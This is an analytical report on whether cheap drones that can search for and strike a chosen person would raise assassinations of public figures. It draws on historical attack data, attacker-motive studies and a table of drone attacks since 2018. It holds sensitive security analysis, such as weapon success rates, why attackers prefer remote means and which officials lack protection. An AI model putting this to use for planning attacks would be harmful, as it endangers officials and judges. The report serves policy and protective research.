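# Cheap Autonomous Targeted Killing and the Protection of Public Figures

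## The argument and its terms

Targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a particular, pre-selected person, by a state or by anyone else. The practice is very old. A bodyguard murdered the father of Alexander the Great, and Roman senators murdered Julius Caesar. Killers later added guns, bombs and poison to the knife, and recently small armed drones, while governments built up guards and intelligence services to stop them. The war in Ukraine has made the FPV ("first-person view") drone familiar. It is a small, fast machine whose pilot steers it using video from its camera. It typically costs less than 500 dollars to assemble, according to an article on drones and terrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, and software is taking over more of the flying and aiming. The question is whether a cheap machine that can look for a person and strike changes whom a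 state can keep alive, and how that would affect politics.

People worried about cheap assassination machines before they existed. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other signatories of a call to ban autonomous weapons described them as "ideal for tasks such as assassinations" and expected them to become "ubiquitous and cheap" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast of how criminals, terrorists and states might exploit the technology, included a fictional police report in which a cleaning robot recognises a finance minister, approaches and explodes. The investigators trace the robot to a shop where somebody paid cash, but can trace it no further.

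### Telling the killings apart

In this report, assassination means the targeted killing of a public figure for a political purpose. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2004 to 2010, reserved "targeted killing" for states and their agents. *Killing in the Name of the State* (Trenta and Avramov, 2026) defines state-sponsored assassination as the killing, in peacetime and for distinct political reasons, of a prominent person whom the state has selected and precisely identified beforehand. Those limits suit a study of state conduct but fit poorly with a question about weapons that may spread from states to everyone else, so the definitions here apply regardless of who the killer is or whether there is a war.

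The terms "assassination" and "targeted killing" also have legal connotations. Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta, in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), describe how the United States criticised Israel's assassinations of Palestinian activists until September 2001, then took up the practice itself and called it "targeted killing", which put it in the language of armed conflict. This report uses both terms to describe an act, without implying that it was legal or illegal. In this usage, the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, by the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026 was both a targeted killing and an assassination.

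Suppose a drone kills a soldier because he was the first man it found. Nobody chose him, so his death is not a targeted killing, even if no human approved the strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that something close to this happened near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, when ten drones that found their own targets killed at least two combatants. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described the method as "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such a weapon may frighten infantrymen, but it is of little use for killing a particular general whose location is unknown.

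Killing an enemy general chosen by name is a targeted killing, and in wartime it may well be lawful. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Assassination in the Law of War* that the law of war has long allowed attacks on individual enemy officers, even far from the front. The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel saw nothing wrong in a soldier creeping into the enemy camp at night and stabbing the general in his tent. Lawyers call a wartime killing an assassination only if it involves treachery, such as a feigned surrender, or a price on the enemy's head. Ordinary usage is looser. In February 2026, gunmen shot Vladimir Alekseyev, the deputy head of Russian military intelligence, in a Moscow apartment block. The historian Simon Ball, in *Has 2026 Changed the World of Assassination?*, counted the attack as part of an "assassination struggle" between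 Ukraine and Russia. Under the definition above, whether the attack counts as assassination depends on its purpose. Disrupting the work of Russian military intelligence is a military aim and frightening the Russian leadership is a political one, and whoever sent the gunmen may have had both in mind.

In July 2020 a gunman came to the New Jersey house of Esther Salas, a US federal judge, killed her 20-year-old son and wounded her husband. Police described the man as a disgruntled lawyer, according to PBS News' *'Lives are at stake'* (2025). An attack on a judge's home is aimed at a particular person, so it belongs with targeted killings, but revenge for a grievance in court is a private motive and would keep it out of most lists of assassinations. Such an attack can still have public effects. Thanawala (2026), in *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports about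 threats*, describes two studies that drew on testimony from dozens of federal judges. One judge admitted considering a different ruling to avoid vitriol that might endanger the judge's family. This report therefore also covers attacks with private or unclear motives, even where the word assassination does not fit them.

### Protection and its price

Protective security means all the measures that keep attackers away from a person or limit the harm they do: intelligence, secrecy of movements, guards, barriers and emergency response. A protectee is someone who receives it from a state or private body. The boundary is unclear, because many of the judges in those studies were protectees partly through their own efforts, having varied their commutes, hired private guards or installed panic buttons.

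Scholars of international relations devised the idea of an offence-defence balance for wars of conquest. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. Applied to protecting people, it is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. To use invented figures, if an attacker spends an extra 1,000 dollars and a state must spend 50,000 dollars to bring the danger back to its previous level, the ratio is fifty to one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) lists several other things that people mean by the phrase, including the extent of damage and the scope for coercion, and concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible.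 One can at least try to measure the cost ratio.

The cost ratio between attacker and defender may not be the same for a hundred drones as for one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a 2019 review by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. The answer varied widely between military technologies, and missiles probably favoured the attacker. Defence can still be affordable when the ratio favours the attacker. A rich state can easily afford to outspend a lone attacker fifty to one to protect a dozen ministers. Protecting every judge, mayor and exiled journalist is harder to afford, because the defender pays for each person every day, while the attacker pays only when there is an attempt.

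### Degrees of autonomy

The term "killer robots" covers several abilities that engineers build separately. A person flies a piloted drone into its target by watching the video feed, and the attack usually fails if the radio link drops. With last-mile targeting, a person still finds and picks the target, but software then keeps the drone on it even if the link fails. A growing number of FPV drones in Ukraine have this feature, which adds a few hundred dollars to the price.

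Autonomous search goes further. The software searches an area and strikes whatever matches a category that people set beforehand, such as a vehicle, a building or a human figure. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to any operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they had "selected a target category, not a victim".

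Autonomous identification is the ability to establish that the person in view is one particular individual, which is harder than detecting that a human is present. Search-and-strike, which combines locating a target and hitting it, is targeted killing by machine only if it includes identification. Last-mile targeting is now common and systems that search autonomously have already killed people, so the dispute about cheap drones is largely about identification.

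A weapon need not acquire these abilities in order. According to Iran's account of the 2020 killing of its nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *State-sponsored assassination*, operators controlled a gun remotely over a satellite link while facial recognition confirmed his identity. If the account is accurate, a machine identified him while people kept control of the weapon.

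A bodyguard therefore learns less than one might expect from hearing that a weapon is "autonomous". In this report, the word applies when no person steers or approves the last steps of an attack. This excludes last-mile targeting, where a person has already approved the strike. Official definitions are similar. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take as standard the wording of the US Department of Defense, which covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after activation. They point out that landmines and decades-old missile interceptors meet this test. A landmine counts as autonomous even though it cannot tell one person from another.

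### The five premises

The case for alarm runs as follows.

1. The means of attack become cheap and widely available.
2. A machine can find and hit one particular person.
3. Defence cannot keep pace at a bearable cost.
4. Attempts, or successes, therefore rise.
5. Killings, or the fear of them, change politics.

The claim about cheapness is the best supported part of the argument. A Hoover Institution paper warned that insurgents and terrorists would gain long-range autonomous weapons of a kind that only large, wealthy states had until very recently. In April 2026, *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War* (Ahmad and Clarke, 2026) described drones as "cheap, expendable, and mass-produced". Ukraine alone planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Availability does not establish use, so "Remote and drone attacks on public figures since 2018" examines how often people who want to kill a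 public figure have used a drone.

The argument is most open to challenge on whether a machine can find one particular person, and Ball gives the main reason. High-end assassination, on this account, depends on an immense apparatus of signals, satellite and human intelligence that takes years to build and that only states can build. The weapon is easy by comparison. Russia and Ukraine have more experience of small drones than any other countries, yet their secret services carry out their assassinations mostly with small arms and car bombs, and Israel relied mainly on missiles from crewed aircraft in its campaign against Iran's leaders. This is strong evidence about people protected by a state, but weaker evidence about the much larger number of public figures who are not. The man who went to Judge Salas's house had no help from an intelligence service. Still, face-recognition software can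 identify a target only once it is in the right street. The section "Whether a cheap drone can find one particular person" covers the technical side.

Three sections test the premise about defence. "How Ukraine and Russia stop small drones" and "Drone defence in cities at peace" cover counter-drone defence, which means detecting and tracking hostile drones and stopping them by jamming, interception, barriers or arresting the pilot. "Who gets protection and what more of it would cost" covers the cost of protection.

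The "therefore" in the fourth premise holds only if some people who would kill a public figure now hold back for reasons that a cheap drone removes. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggests how automation could remove such reasons. Automation could let more kinds of attackers act, more often, and against targets not previously worth the trouble. An attacker far from the scene also runs less risk and sees less of the victim. Attribution, or establishing who carried out or ordered an attack, would become harder. But not every attacker wants anonymity. Authoritarian governments often kill dissidents to send a signal, Trenta and Avramov note, and a signal works poorly if nobody can guess who sent it. "Assassinations since 1875" provides a long record of attempts and success rates against which to judge any rise.

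"What killing leaders does to governments" covers the part of the last premise about deaths, and "Threats of killing as a means of control" covers the part about fear. Fear can have its effect without any additional killings, so the fifth premise could hold even if the fourth were false. A weaker form of the argument doesn't require autonomous identification. Someone who already knows where to find the victim can do with a piloted drone what an earlier attacker did with a rifle, and in that case the argument depends mostly on the premise about defence.

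### Counting killings

A simple piece of arithmetic keeps these claims apart:

killings = attempts × share that reach the target × share of those that kill

Attempts include plots that the police break up before they reach the target. Autonomy could raise any of the three factors. It could lead to more attempts because attackers would need less skill and face less risk than in an attack in person. More attempts could reach the target because losing the radio link would no longer end the attack, and better aim could make more strikes fatal. The figures below are invented and do not represent any real country.

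| Invented case | Attempts | Share that reach the target | Share of those that kill | Killings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Twice as many attempts | 200 | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Twice the share get through | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| Every strike that arrives is fatal | 100 | 40% | 100% | 40 |
| All three factors rise by half | 150 | 60% | 75% | about 68 |
| Drones are easy to launch but easy to stop | 300 | 10% | 50% | 15 |

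Because the factors multiply, modest increases in all of them more than triple the deaths. The two shares cannot exceed 100 per cent, but attempts have no upper limit, so a very large rise in killings would have to come mostly from more people trying. In the last row, attempts triple while deaths fall, which is why the fourth premise is worded to cover a rise in attempts or successes.

An increase in one factor can also lower another. Suppose the original 100 attackers still kill 20 people, and cheap drones attract 400 beginners. One in twenty beginners gets through, and half of those kill someone, which adds 10 deaths. Killings rise by half, but the overall success rate falls from 20 per cent to 6. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that protection was improving.

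Real data rarely come in this form. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Causes and Impact of Political Assassinations*, by Arie Perliger, identified 758 attacks worldwide between 1946 and early 2013 that killed 954 politically active people whom the attackers meant to kill, about 14 a year. Heads of state made up 17 per cent of the targets. The count excludes failed attempts and the deaths of bystanders, so it would not include a death like that of Judge Salas's son. It therefore gives only the product of the three factors. Separating them requires a record of failed attempts, which may omit plots that the police stop quietly or the plotter abandons.

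## Assassinations since 1875: weapons, attackers and success rates

*Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2007) records 298 assassination attempts on national leaders worldwide from 1875 to 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. To test whether killing a leader changes a country's institutions or its wars, the study compares countries whose leader died in an attack with countries whose leader survived one, so Jones and Olken had to record failures as carefully as deaths.

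These numbers can go into the three-factor sum if using the weapon stands in for reaching the target.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on record | 298 | |
| Attacker used the weapon | 251 | 84% |
| Leader died | 59 | 24% |

On average, a national leader was assassinated about once every two years. The share of armed attacks that killed their target stayed near 25 per cent throughout, although both weapons and bodyguards changed a great deal.

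The 84 per cent is probably too high, because the record misses many foiled or abandoned plots. The US Secret Service, which guards presidents and some other officials, could draw on its own files. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) describes its study of 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American between 1949 and 1996. Only 43 of them, about half, had carried out an attack, and the study still leaves out anyone whom police stopped before the final approach.

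Counts of assassinations also depend on whether they include plots. An older collection, the *Data Bank of Assassinations (1948-1967)*, includes plots as well as attacks and lists 409 events in 84 countries, or about twenty a year. For nearly the same years, *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (Perliger, 2015), the full study behind the Combating Terrorism Center's article, counts about five lethal attacks a year. The two collections define their targets differently, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to how many attempts fail.

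### Fewer attempts for each leader

A leader's yearly risk of assassination was nearly 1 per cent in the 1910s and under 0.3 per cent by the end of the period Jones and Olken studied. If a quarter of armed attacks kill, those risks imply about four attacks a year for every hundred leaders in the 1910s and slightly more than one by the end. That is a drop of about two-thirds, during decades when automatic weapons and plastic explosive spread around the world.

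The absolute number of attacks hardly changed. There were around fifty independent states in the 1910s and around 190 in 2004, which works out at roughly two attacks a year in both periods. The death rate for the 1910s is also uncertain, because 1 per cent a year among fifty leaders means about five deaths in the decade, and one death more or less would change the rate by a fifth.

The decline seems to have continued since the data end in 2004. The obvious assassinations of leaders in office since then are those of João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau, whom soldiers killed in 2009, Jovenel Moïse of Haiti, whom gunmen shot at home in 2021, and Ali Khamenei in 2026. A rate of 0.3 per cent a year among 190 leaders would have produced about a dozen deaths in those 22 years. A thorough search might add names, but it would have to quadruple the list to bring the rate back to 0.3 per cent. So if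 the fourth premise implies that assassinations should have risen as small drones became cheap, there is no sign of that rise among heads of state and government. But heads of state have the most protection, so the premise could fail for them and still hold for a judge or a mayor.

### Bombs and the bomber's survival

Attackers used guns in 55 per cent of the attempts in Jones and Olken's data and killed the leader in about 30 per cent of those cases. They used explosives in 31 per cent and killed the leader in about 7 per cent of those cases. Bombs grew more common over the period despite their lower success rate. Jones and Olken suggest in a footnote that this may be because a bomber is more likely to survive the attack than a gunman.

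If they are right, some attackers accept a much lower chance of success in exchange for a better chance of surviving or avoiding capture. A remote weapon could then spread among assassins even if it were no better at killing, as long as it was safer for the attacker.

If attackers switched from guns to a weapon that kills less often, deaths would rise only if attempts increased enough to offset the lower success rate. Suppose fifty attackers with guns would have killed 15 leaders, a success rate of 30 per cent. If all fifty switched to a weapon that kills 7 per cent of the time, they would kill three or four. About 214 attempts, more than four times as many, would be needed to bring the toll back to 15. If the new weapon killed 15 per cent of the time, 100 attempts would be enough. The extra attempts would have to come from people who would not have attacked with a gun.

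Attackers may choose bombs because a leader is hard to approach, so the 7 per cent success rate may partly reflect the target rather than the weapon. Perliger's figures, which cover only lethal attacks but include opposition leaders, legislators and diplomats, give some support to this. Firearms account for 72 per cent of the attacks in his data and bombs of all kinds for 20 per cent, a ratio of less than four to one. Jones and Olken's rates imply a ratio of between seven and eight to one for national leaders. Bombs may work better against people with fewer guards, although Perliger's data also start later, when bombs were more common. However, he found no significant difference between the weapons used on heads of state and party leaders and those used on other targets.

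Someone who plants a bomb has to guess where the target will be, and the target can be late or in another room. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying and killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt. A piloted drone can follow a moving person, so its kill rate might be closer to a gun's if the pilot can find the target and defenders don't stop the drone.

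### Earlier cheap and remote weapons

Dynamite went on sale in the late 1860s, when factories were already making revolvers in large numbers. Both weapons frightened governments. In 1881, after several failures, Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a hand-thrown bomb, which also killed the man who threw it. Between 1894 and 1901 anarchists murdered a president of France, a prime minister of Spain, the empress of Austria, the king of Italy and a president of the United States. After the Italian king's death, *Political Assassination* (1900), published in the London medical weekly *The Hospital*, argued that the crime had "entered upon a new phase", and that earlier killers of kings had hated one particular ruler and had no quarrel with monarchy in general.

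Three of those five killers used revolvers, two used blades and none used dynamite. Police or bystanders seized all five at or near the scene. The killers wanted the public to know who they were and why they had acted, so escape mattered little to them. Explosives did make it easier to attack groups. In 1893 an anarchist threw a bomb into the French Chamber of Deputies, wounding dozens of people but killing nobody.

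It is unclear whether the new weapons led to more attempts. The 1890s were a dangerous decade for rulers, but the risk to national leaders was nearly 1 per cent in the 1910s, more than forty years after dynamite appeared, and the revolutions and wars of that decade seem to explain this better than dynamite does. Governments responded mainly with policing. Italy convened a conference in Rome in 1898 at which states discussed how to share information about anarchists, and the Secret Service took over the protection of presidents after President McKinley's murder in 1901.

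The light automatic gun is the strongest candidate for a cheap weapon that drove up killings. Perliger attributes 46 per cent of lethal attacks between 1945 and 2013 to submachine guns, more than to any other weapon. Attacks averaged 5 a year up to 1969 and about 14.5 a year from 1970 onward. He doubts that better reporting explains the increase, because the killing of a politician is hard to hide and the numbers did not keep rising after the 1970s. But submachine guns were already widespread by 1945, 25 years before the increase. Attacks peaked in the early 1970s, in 1993 and 1994, and in the mid-2000s. Perliger links each peak to violent political transitions in particular regions, such as the Balkans in the 1990s and Afghanistan and Pakistan in the 2000s.

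A rifle with a telescopic sight is the closest older equivalent of the armed drone, since it lets the attacker stay far from the victim and perhaps get away. Sniper rifles account for 2 per cent of Perliger's attacks, or about 15 in 67 years, though people often think of rifles as the assassin's weapon. Assassins used them to kill John F. Kennedy in 1963 and Martin Luther King in 1968. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Secret Service* (2026) counts ten American presidents whom assassins have directly assaulted. Four died, three of them from pistol shots at close range.

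Perliger argues that most assassins attack from close range, though they would rather strike from a distance, because long-range weapons require more money and training. He prices pistols and submachine guns at 150 to 500 dollars and a portable anti-aircraft missile at 5,000 to 38,000. An FPV drone now costs about as much as a pistol. If Perliger is right, cheap drones remove the financial obstacle to attacking from a distance, and software that does some of the flying reduces the training needed. His explanation works less well for rifles. A hunting rifle is an ordinary purchase in much of the United States, where millions of people know how to use one, yet most attackers there still came close. Some of them may not have cared much about distance.

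Protective services adapted to the rifle in response to attacks. American presidents stopped riding in open cars after John F. Kennedy's assassination in Dallas. In July 2024 a gunman with a rifle wounded Donald Trump and killed a spectator at a rally in Pennsylvania, and the Secret Service then began to put ballistic glass around the podium at outdoor rallies. A rifleman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university in September 2025. Two such attacks within fourteen months may mean that American assassins are using rifles more often, or the timing may be chance.

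Car bombs separated attackers from their targets still further, in both time and distance. Irish republicans used one to kill the British politician Airey Neave in 1979, and a truck bomb killed the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 other people in Beirut in 2005. Car bombs account for 6 per cent of the attacks in Perliger's data. Apart from the IRA's campaign in the United Kingdom, assassins used them mostly in developing countries. Bombs of all kinds, including suicide bombs, account for 20 per cent, or about 150 attacks. Even if all of these took place after 1969, they would amount to three or four a year, a little over a third of the rise from 5 to 14.5 attacks a year, so most of the increase must have come from attackers with guns.

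Protecting officials against car bombs proved expensive, and the state has to keep paying for it whether or not anyone plants a bomb. Guards learned to search vehicles, and governments moved traffic and parking away from public buildings. Britain closed off Downing Street with gates in 1989. In 1991 the IRA fired mortars at the street during a cabinet meeting but killed no one.

### Legislators, mayors and candidates

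Legislators are the largest group of victims in Perliger's data, at 21 per cent, but his study found that assassins in democracies "almost never" target them. Most of these legislators were killed in civil wars or similar conflicts. The Combating Terrorism Center cites Iran, where assassins killed at least 34 legislators in 1981 while the new revolutionary regime was consolidating its power. Governors, mayors and other regional or local politicians account for 5 per cent of victims, and candidates for office for 3 per cent.

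Those data stop in early 2013, and later killings have weakened the claim about democracies. Two British members of parliament have since been murdered, Jo Cox in 2016 and David Amess in 2021. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a leading Democrat in Minnesota's legislature, and her husband, and wounded a state senator and his wife. The victims also include local officials, such as the German district president Walter Lübcke and the mayor of Gdańsk, Paweł Adamowicz, both killed in 2019. In Mexico, more than thirty candidates and would-be candidates were murdered in the run-up to the 2024 elections.

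For a rough comparison with earlier years, James, Mullen and colleagues (2007), in *The role of mental disorder in attacks on European politicians 1990–2004*, looked for every non-terrorist attack on an elected politician in Western Europe and found 24 in fifteen years. Five involved deaths and eight involved serious injuries. In the United States, Fein and Vossekuil counted two attacks on members of Congress in the half century after 1949. Gunmen then shot Representatives Gabrielle Giffords in 2011 and Steve Scalise in 2017, matching the earlier total in half the time.

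The numbers are so small that a few extra cases can look like a trend, but the apparent trend is the opposite of the one for national leaders. If the danger to legislators and local officials is growing, the growth began without drones. The killers of Cox, Amess, Hortman, Lübcke and Adamowicz all used guns or knives at close range. One plausible reason for the difference is that a head of government has a full-time guard, while a state legislator usually has none.

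### Who attacks, and why

The Secret Service began its study, the Exceptional Case Study Project, after a run of four incidents that alarmed its agents but got little press coverage. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), two of the four ended in convictions and two in psychiatric facilities, and the agency's leaders realised that they knew little about how such people behave. The psychologist Robert Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil spent five years on the 83 cases, reviewing records and interviewing some of the attackers in prison. They published the results in a journal article, *Assassination in the United States* (1999), among other publications.

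The 83 people studied fit no single profile. They ranged in age from 16 to 73, and almost half had attended college or graduate school. About two-thirds seemed socially isolated, and more than half had suffered a serious loss or setback in the year before they acted. Most had handled weapons, but few had any formal training. Sixty-seven acted alone, and 16 belonged to groups.

The motives were mostly personal. Fein and Vossekuil list eight: gaining fame, avenging a perceived wrong, ending personal pain (including by being killed), drawing attention to a problem, saving the country or the world, forming a special relationship with the target, making money and bringing about political change. Passages from the 1999 article quoted on Good Authority, a political science site, name only one lone attacker who might have had a mainly political motive. He was Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert Kennedy,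 and he may have wanted notoriety more.

A remote weapon suits some motives better than others. Someone who kills for money or revenge gains a lot from being far away, but distance doesn't help someone who wants to be killed by the police or to have a special relationship with a film star. It is less clear how well a remote weapon suits attackers who want fame, because an anonymous drone would deny them credit, but they could claim the attack afterwards.

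Fame was a motive in 38 per cent of the 74 incidents the Secret Service studied. The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and the FBI profiler Molly Amman extended the research in *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (2016), which covers 56 incidents and 58 attackers. Only one attacker, Andrew Cunanan, who murdered the fashion designer Gianni Versace in 1997, showed any sign of seeking fame. In *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, Meloy calls this contrast the study's most striking finding but only suggestive, because the researchers worked from public information and could not interview anyone. Attackers who talk to a psychologist may admit to vanity that newspaper reports miss. If the change is real, fewer attackers have a desire for fame that would keep them from using an anonymous weapon.

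Fein and Vossekuil describe attacks as the outcome of weeks, months or even years of thought. Would-be attackers worked out where the target would be, considered how security might respond and sometimes rehearsed. They also had to decide whether and how to escape, and whether to leave a letter in case they died. *Preventing Assassination*, an earlier summary of the project, reports that more than 40 per cent had taken an interest in assassination before they approached their eventual target. Many of the 83 had considered several targets. Some who wanted notoriety thought about governors or members of Congress before settling on the president, and others changed their minds because one target seemed out of reach. One would-be attacker said they would have voted for the official they targeted.

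Researchers disagree about how far mental illness drives these attacks. Fein and Vossekuil wrote that it "only rarely plays a key role", and that even seriously ill attackers could usually plan. James and colleagues conducted their European study partly to test this view, and judged ten of the 24 attackers to be psychotic, four drunk and nine politically motivated. Drones that require patience and practice might screen out some of the most disturbed people, but Fein and Vossekuil's American findings give little reason to rely on this, since most of the ill attackers were organised enough to carry out a plan.

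Worldwide, Perliger classes only 8.9 per cent of assassins as lone attackers. At least half belonged to a known terrorist group, 15.1 per cent to the military or security forces and 14.4 per cent to a ruling party. More than half had already taken part in other crimes, and at least a quarter had military training. He suggests that groups send experienced members because a failed attempt would do the group serious harm, and perhaps because the police already know these members.

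Organisations have more reason to value distance than most of the American loners did, because a captured attacker can name the person who gave the order. A remote attack protects both the attacker and the sponsor, at least until investigators trace the weapon. Suicide bombers carried out only 5 per cent of the attacks in Perliger's data, so most groups did not ask their members to die on purpose. The people with the strongest motive to adopt a safer weapon therefore also have the most training and money, and they could already obtain long-range weapons if they wanted them badly enough.

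### Whether intent or means sets the limit

Much of this history supports the claim that people who want to kill a public figure have had adequate means for more than a century, and that what varies is how many people want to. A pistol is cheap, and when attackers actually used a gun against a national leader, they killed the leader nearly a third of the time. Yet only about two attempts on national leaders are recorded worldwide each year.

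The timing of attacks also fits this claim, because their frequency changed faster than the available weapons did. Perliger (2017), in *The Role of Civil Wars and Elections in Inducing Political Assassinations*, links attacks to violent conflict and contested votes. According to his earlier study, Argentina had at least eleven attacks, including failed ones, in the turmoil around Juan Perón's death in 1974, but very few before or afterwards. In Eastern Europe, 85 per cent of assassinations came after 1995, during the transition to democracy. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, carried out almost 40 per cent of their assassinations between 2007 and 2009, when they were losing the war.

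The likelihood of death or a life sentence deters would-be assassins more than the price of a pistol does, and pistols never reduced that risk. A century of cheap guns is therefore weak evidence about a weapon that lets its user stay at home. The best evidence on that question is the growing use of bombs, which suggests that at least some attackers consider their own safety. However, attackers seldom used rifles even where they were easy to buy, which is evidence against this.

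In May 2004 al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, promised ten kilograms of gold, then worth well over 100,000 dollars, to anyone who killed Paul Bremer, the American administrator of Iraq, or Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. Many people in Iraq were armed and hostile at the time, but nobody collected the reward for either man. Guards and distance were enough to keep willing attackers from reaching them. A weapon that made those defences less effective could matter a great deal in such a setting, even if it made nobody more willing to kill.

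Intent also depends partly on what seems possible. To Fein and Vossekuil, a potential assassin is anyone who sees an attack as a desirable, acceptable or "potentially effective" way to reach a goal, and they treat a change in someone's ability to attack as a change in the threat. Their subjects switched targets according to what looked feasible. If a new weapon made a well-guarded official seem reachable, some attackers would probably go back to their first choice of target. If it made judges and mayors much easier to reach than presidents, attackers might turn to them instead, which could shift the danger to people with less protection without changing the total number of attacks.

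The small number of attackers further weakens the claim about intent. Meloy and Amman identified 58 attackers over 21 years, fewer than three a year in a country of around 300 million people. Three more a year would double the rate. Surveys of motives cannot rule out such an increase, because researchers have studied people who attacked or came close, and almost nobody has studied people who considered an attack but gave up because they expected to be caught.

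Even so, a remote weapon would change how police notice an attacker, because someone who intends to use a drone has less need to turn up in person. James, Farnham and colleagues (2022) explain in *Threats to public figures and association with approach* that researchers often study attempts to get near a public figure instead of violence itself, because violence is so rare and most forms of attack require an approach. Protective intelligence teams rely on the same link when they watch for people who keep turning up at events or at an office.

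Other warning signs depend less on the weapon. Two-thirds of the Secret Service's subjects had told relatives, friends or colleagues that they were thinking of an attack, or had written about it in a diary. Police might hear about those who had told someone from a worried relative or colleague. Direct threats are a less useful sign. None of the 43 Americans who carried out an attack sent the target a direct threat first, and most people who do send threats don't intend to act on them, as *Murdered Justice* notes of threats to American police officers, prosecutors and judges.

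## Remote and drone attacks on public figures since 2018

In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, as he spoke at a military parade in Caracas. It was the first known attack on a head of state with drones that anyone could buy. The table lists the best-known cases since 2018. For comparison, it also includes a remotely operated gun, a strike by a large military drone and a reported plot that no government has confirmed.

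| Date | Target | Who | Means | Degree of autonomy | Outcome | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2018 | Nicolás Maduro, president of Venezuela | Dissident soldiers and exiles, according to a self-declared organiser | Two commercial drones | Piloted | Maduro unhurt, seven soldiers wounded | Attack well documented, sponsor in dispute |
| Jan 2019 | Yemeni commanders at a parade | Houthi movement | Military attack drone | People chose the place; no sign of autonomous search | Head of military intelligence died of his wounds | Houthis claimed it; unclear whether they wanted him in particular |
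| Jan 2020 | Qassem Soleimani, Iranian general | United States | Large military drone | Piloted | Killed | US government announced it |
| Nov 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iranian nuclear scientist | Israel, by most accounts | Remotely operated gun | People fired it, software helped | Killed | Death certain; details rest on Iranian statements and unnamed officials |
| Nov 2021 | Mustafa al-Kadhimi, prime minister of Iraq | Unknown; suspicion fell on Iran-backed militias | Small drones | Unclear; no sign that software chose the target | Survived, several guards wounded | Attack certain, culprits unproven |
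| Oct 2024 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | Hezbollah | Military attack drone | People chose the place | House damaged, Netanyahu away | Hezbollah claimed it |
| Oct 2025 | Vladimir Leontyev, Russian-installed head of Nova Kakhovka in occupied Ukraine | Ukrainian forces | Small drones | Probably piloted | Killed | Occupation authorities announced it; unclear whether the pilots knew who he was |
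| Oct 2025 | Bart De Wever, prime minister of Belgium, and other politicians | Young suspects in Antwerp | Drone, still in preparation | Piloted, as far as anyone has said | Police made arrests first | Prosecutors' allegation |
| Oct 2025 | Prosecutor's office in Tijuana, Mexico | Jalisco cartel | One drone or three, depending on the account | Piloted | Vehicles damaged, nobody killed | Attack certain; no named individual as target |
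| June 2026 | Donald Trump and others at a White House event | Eight men from several US states | Drones to cause panic, gunmen to kill | Piloted, as far as anyone has said | Police made arrests first | Indictment; defendants presumed innocent |
| Nov 2026 | Trump and senior officials | Iran | Explosive drones, as one possible method | Unknown | No known attempt | One newspaper, citing unnamed officials |

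The list leaves out drone killings of ordinary soldiers, militants and gang members, and it must miss plots that police stopped without announcing them.

### The attacks that went ahead

Maduro was speaking at a public ceremony, so his attackers did not have to search for him, but the attack still failed. The explosions wounded seven soldiers, and the Venezuelan government said that jamming had sent the drones off course. Some firefighters at first blamed a gas explosion in a nearby flat, but videos of the drones and a later CNN interview with a self-declared organiser left little doubt that the attack was real. The attack's sponsor is still disputed. A Venezuelan court convicted 17 people in 2022, including the opposition legislator Juan Requesens, whose supporters regard the case as political.

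The gun that killed Fakhrizadeh near Tehran worked far better, and his wife, who was travelling with him, survived. Iranian officials first described a gunfight with attackers at the scene, and only later a remotely operated weapon. Israel has never formally admitted the killing, though most accounts attribute it to the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service. The weapon kept the killers out of danger, but the operation still required the resources of a spy agency. Israeli intelligence had followed Fakhrizadeh for years, and agents had to get the gun into Iran.

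The attack on al-Kadhimi is closer to what people fear from cheap drones. In November 2021, small drones attacked the Iraqi prime minister's home in the Green Zone, Baghdad's fortified government district. Iraqi officials said that guards shot down two of the three. The third damaged the house and wounded several guards, and al-Kadhimi appeared on television soon afterwards to call for calm. Nobody claimed the attack, but suspicion fell on Iran-backed militias because parties linked to them had just lost seats in an election and were disputing the result. A militia with allies in parliament had good reason to prefer a weapon that left no attacker at the scene to arrest.

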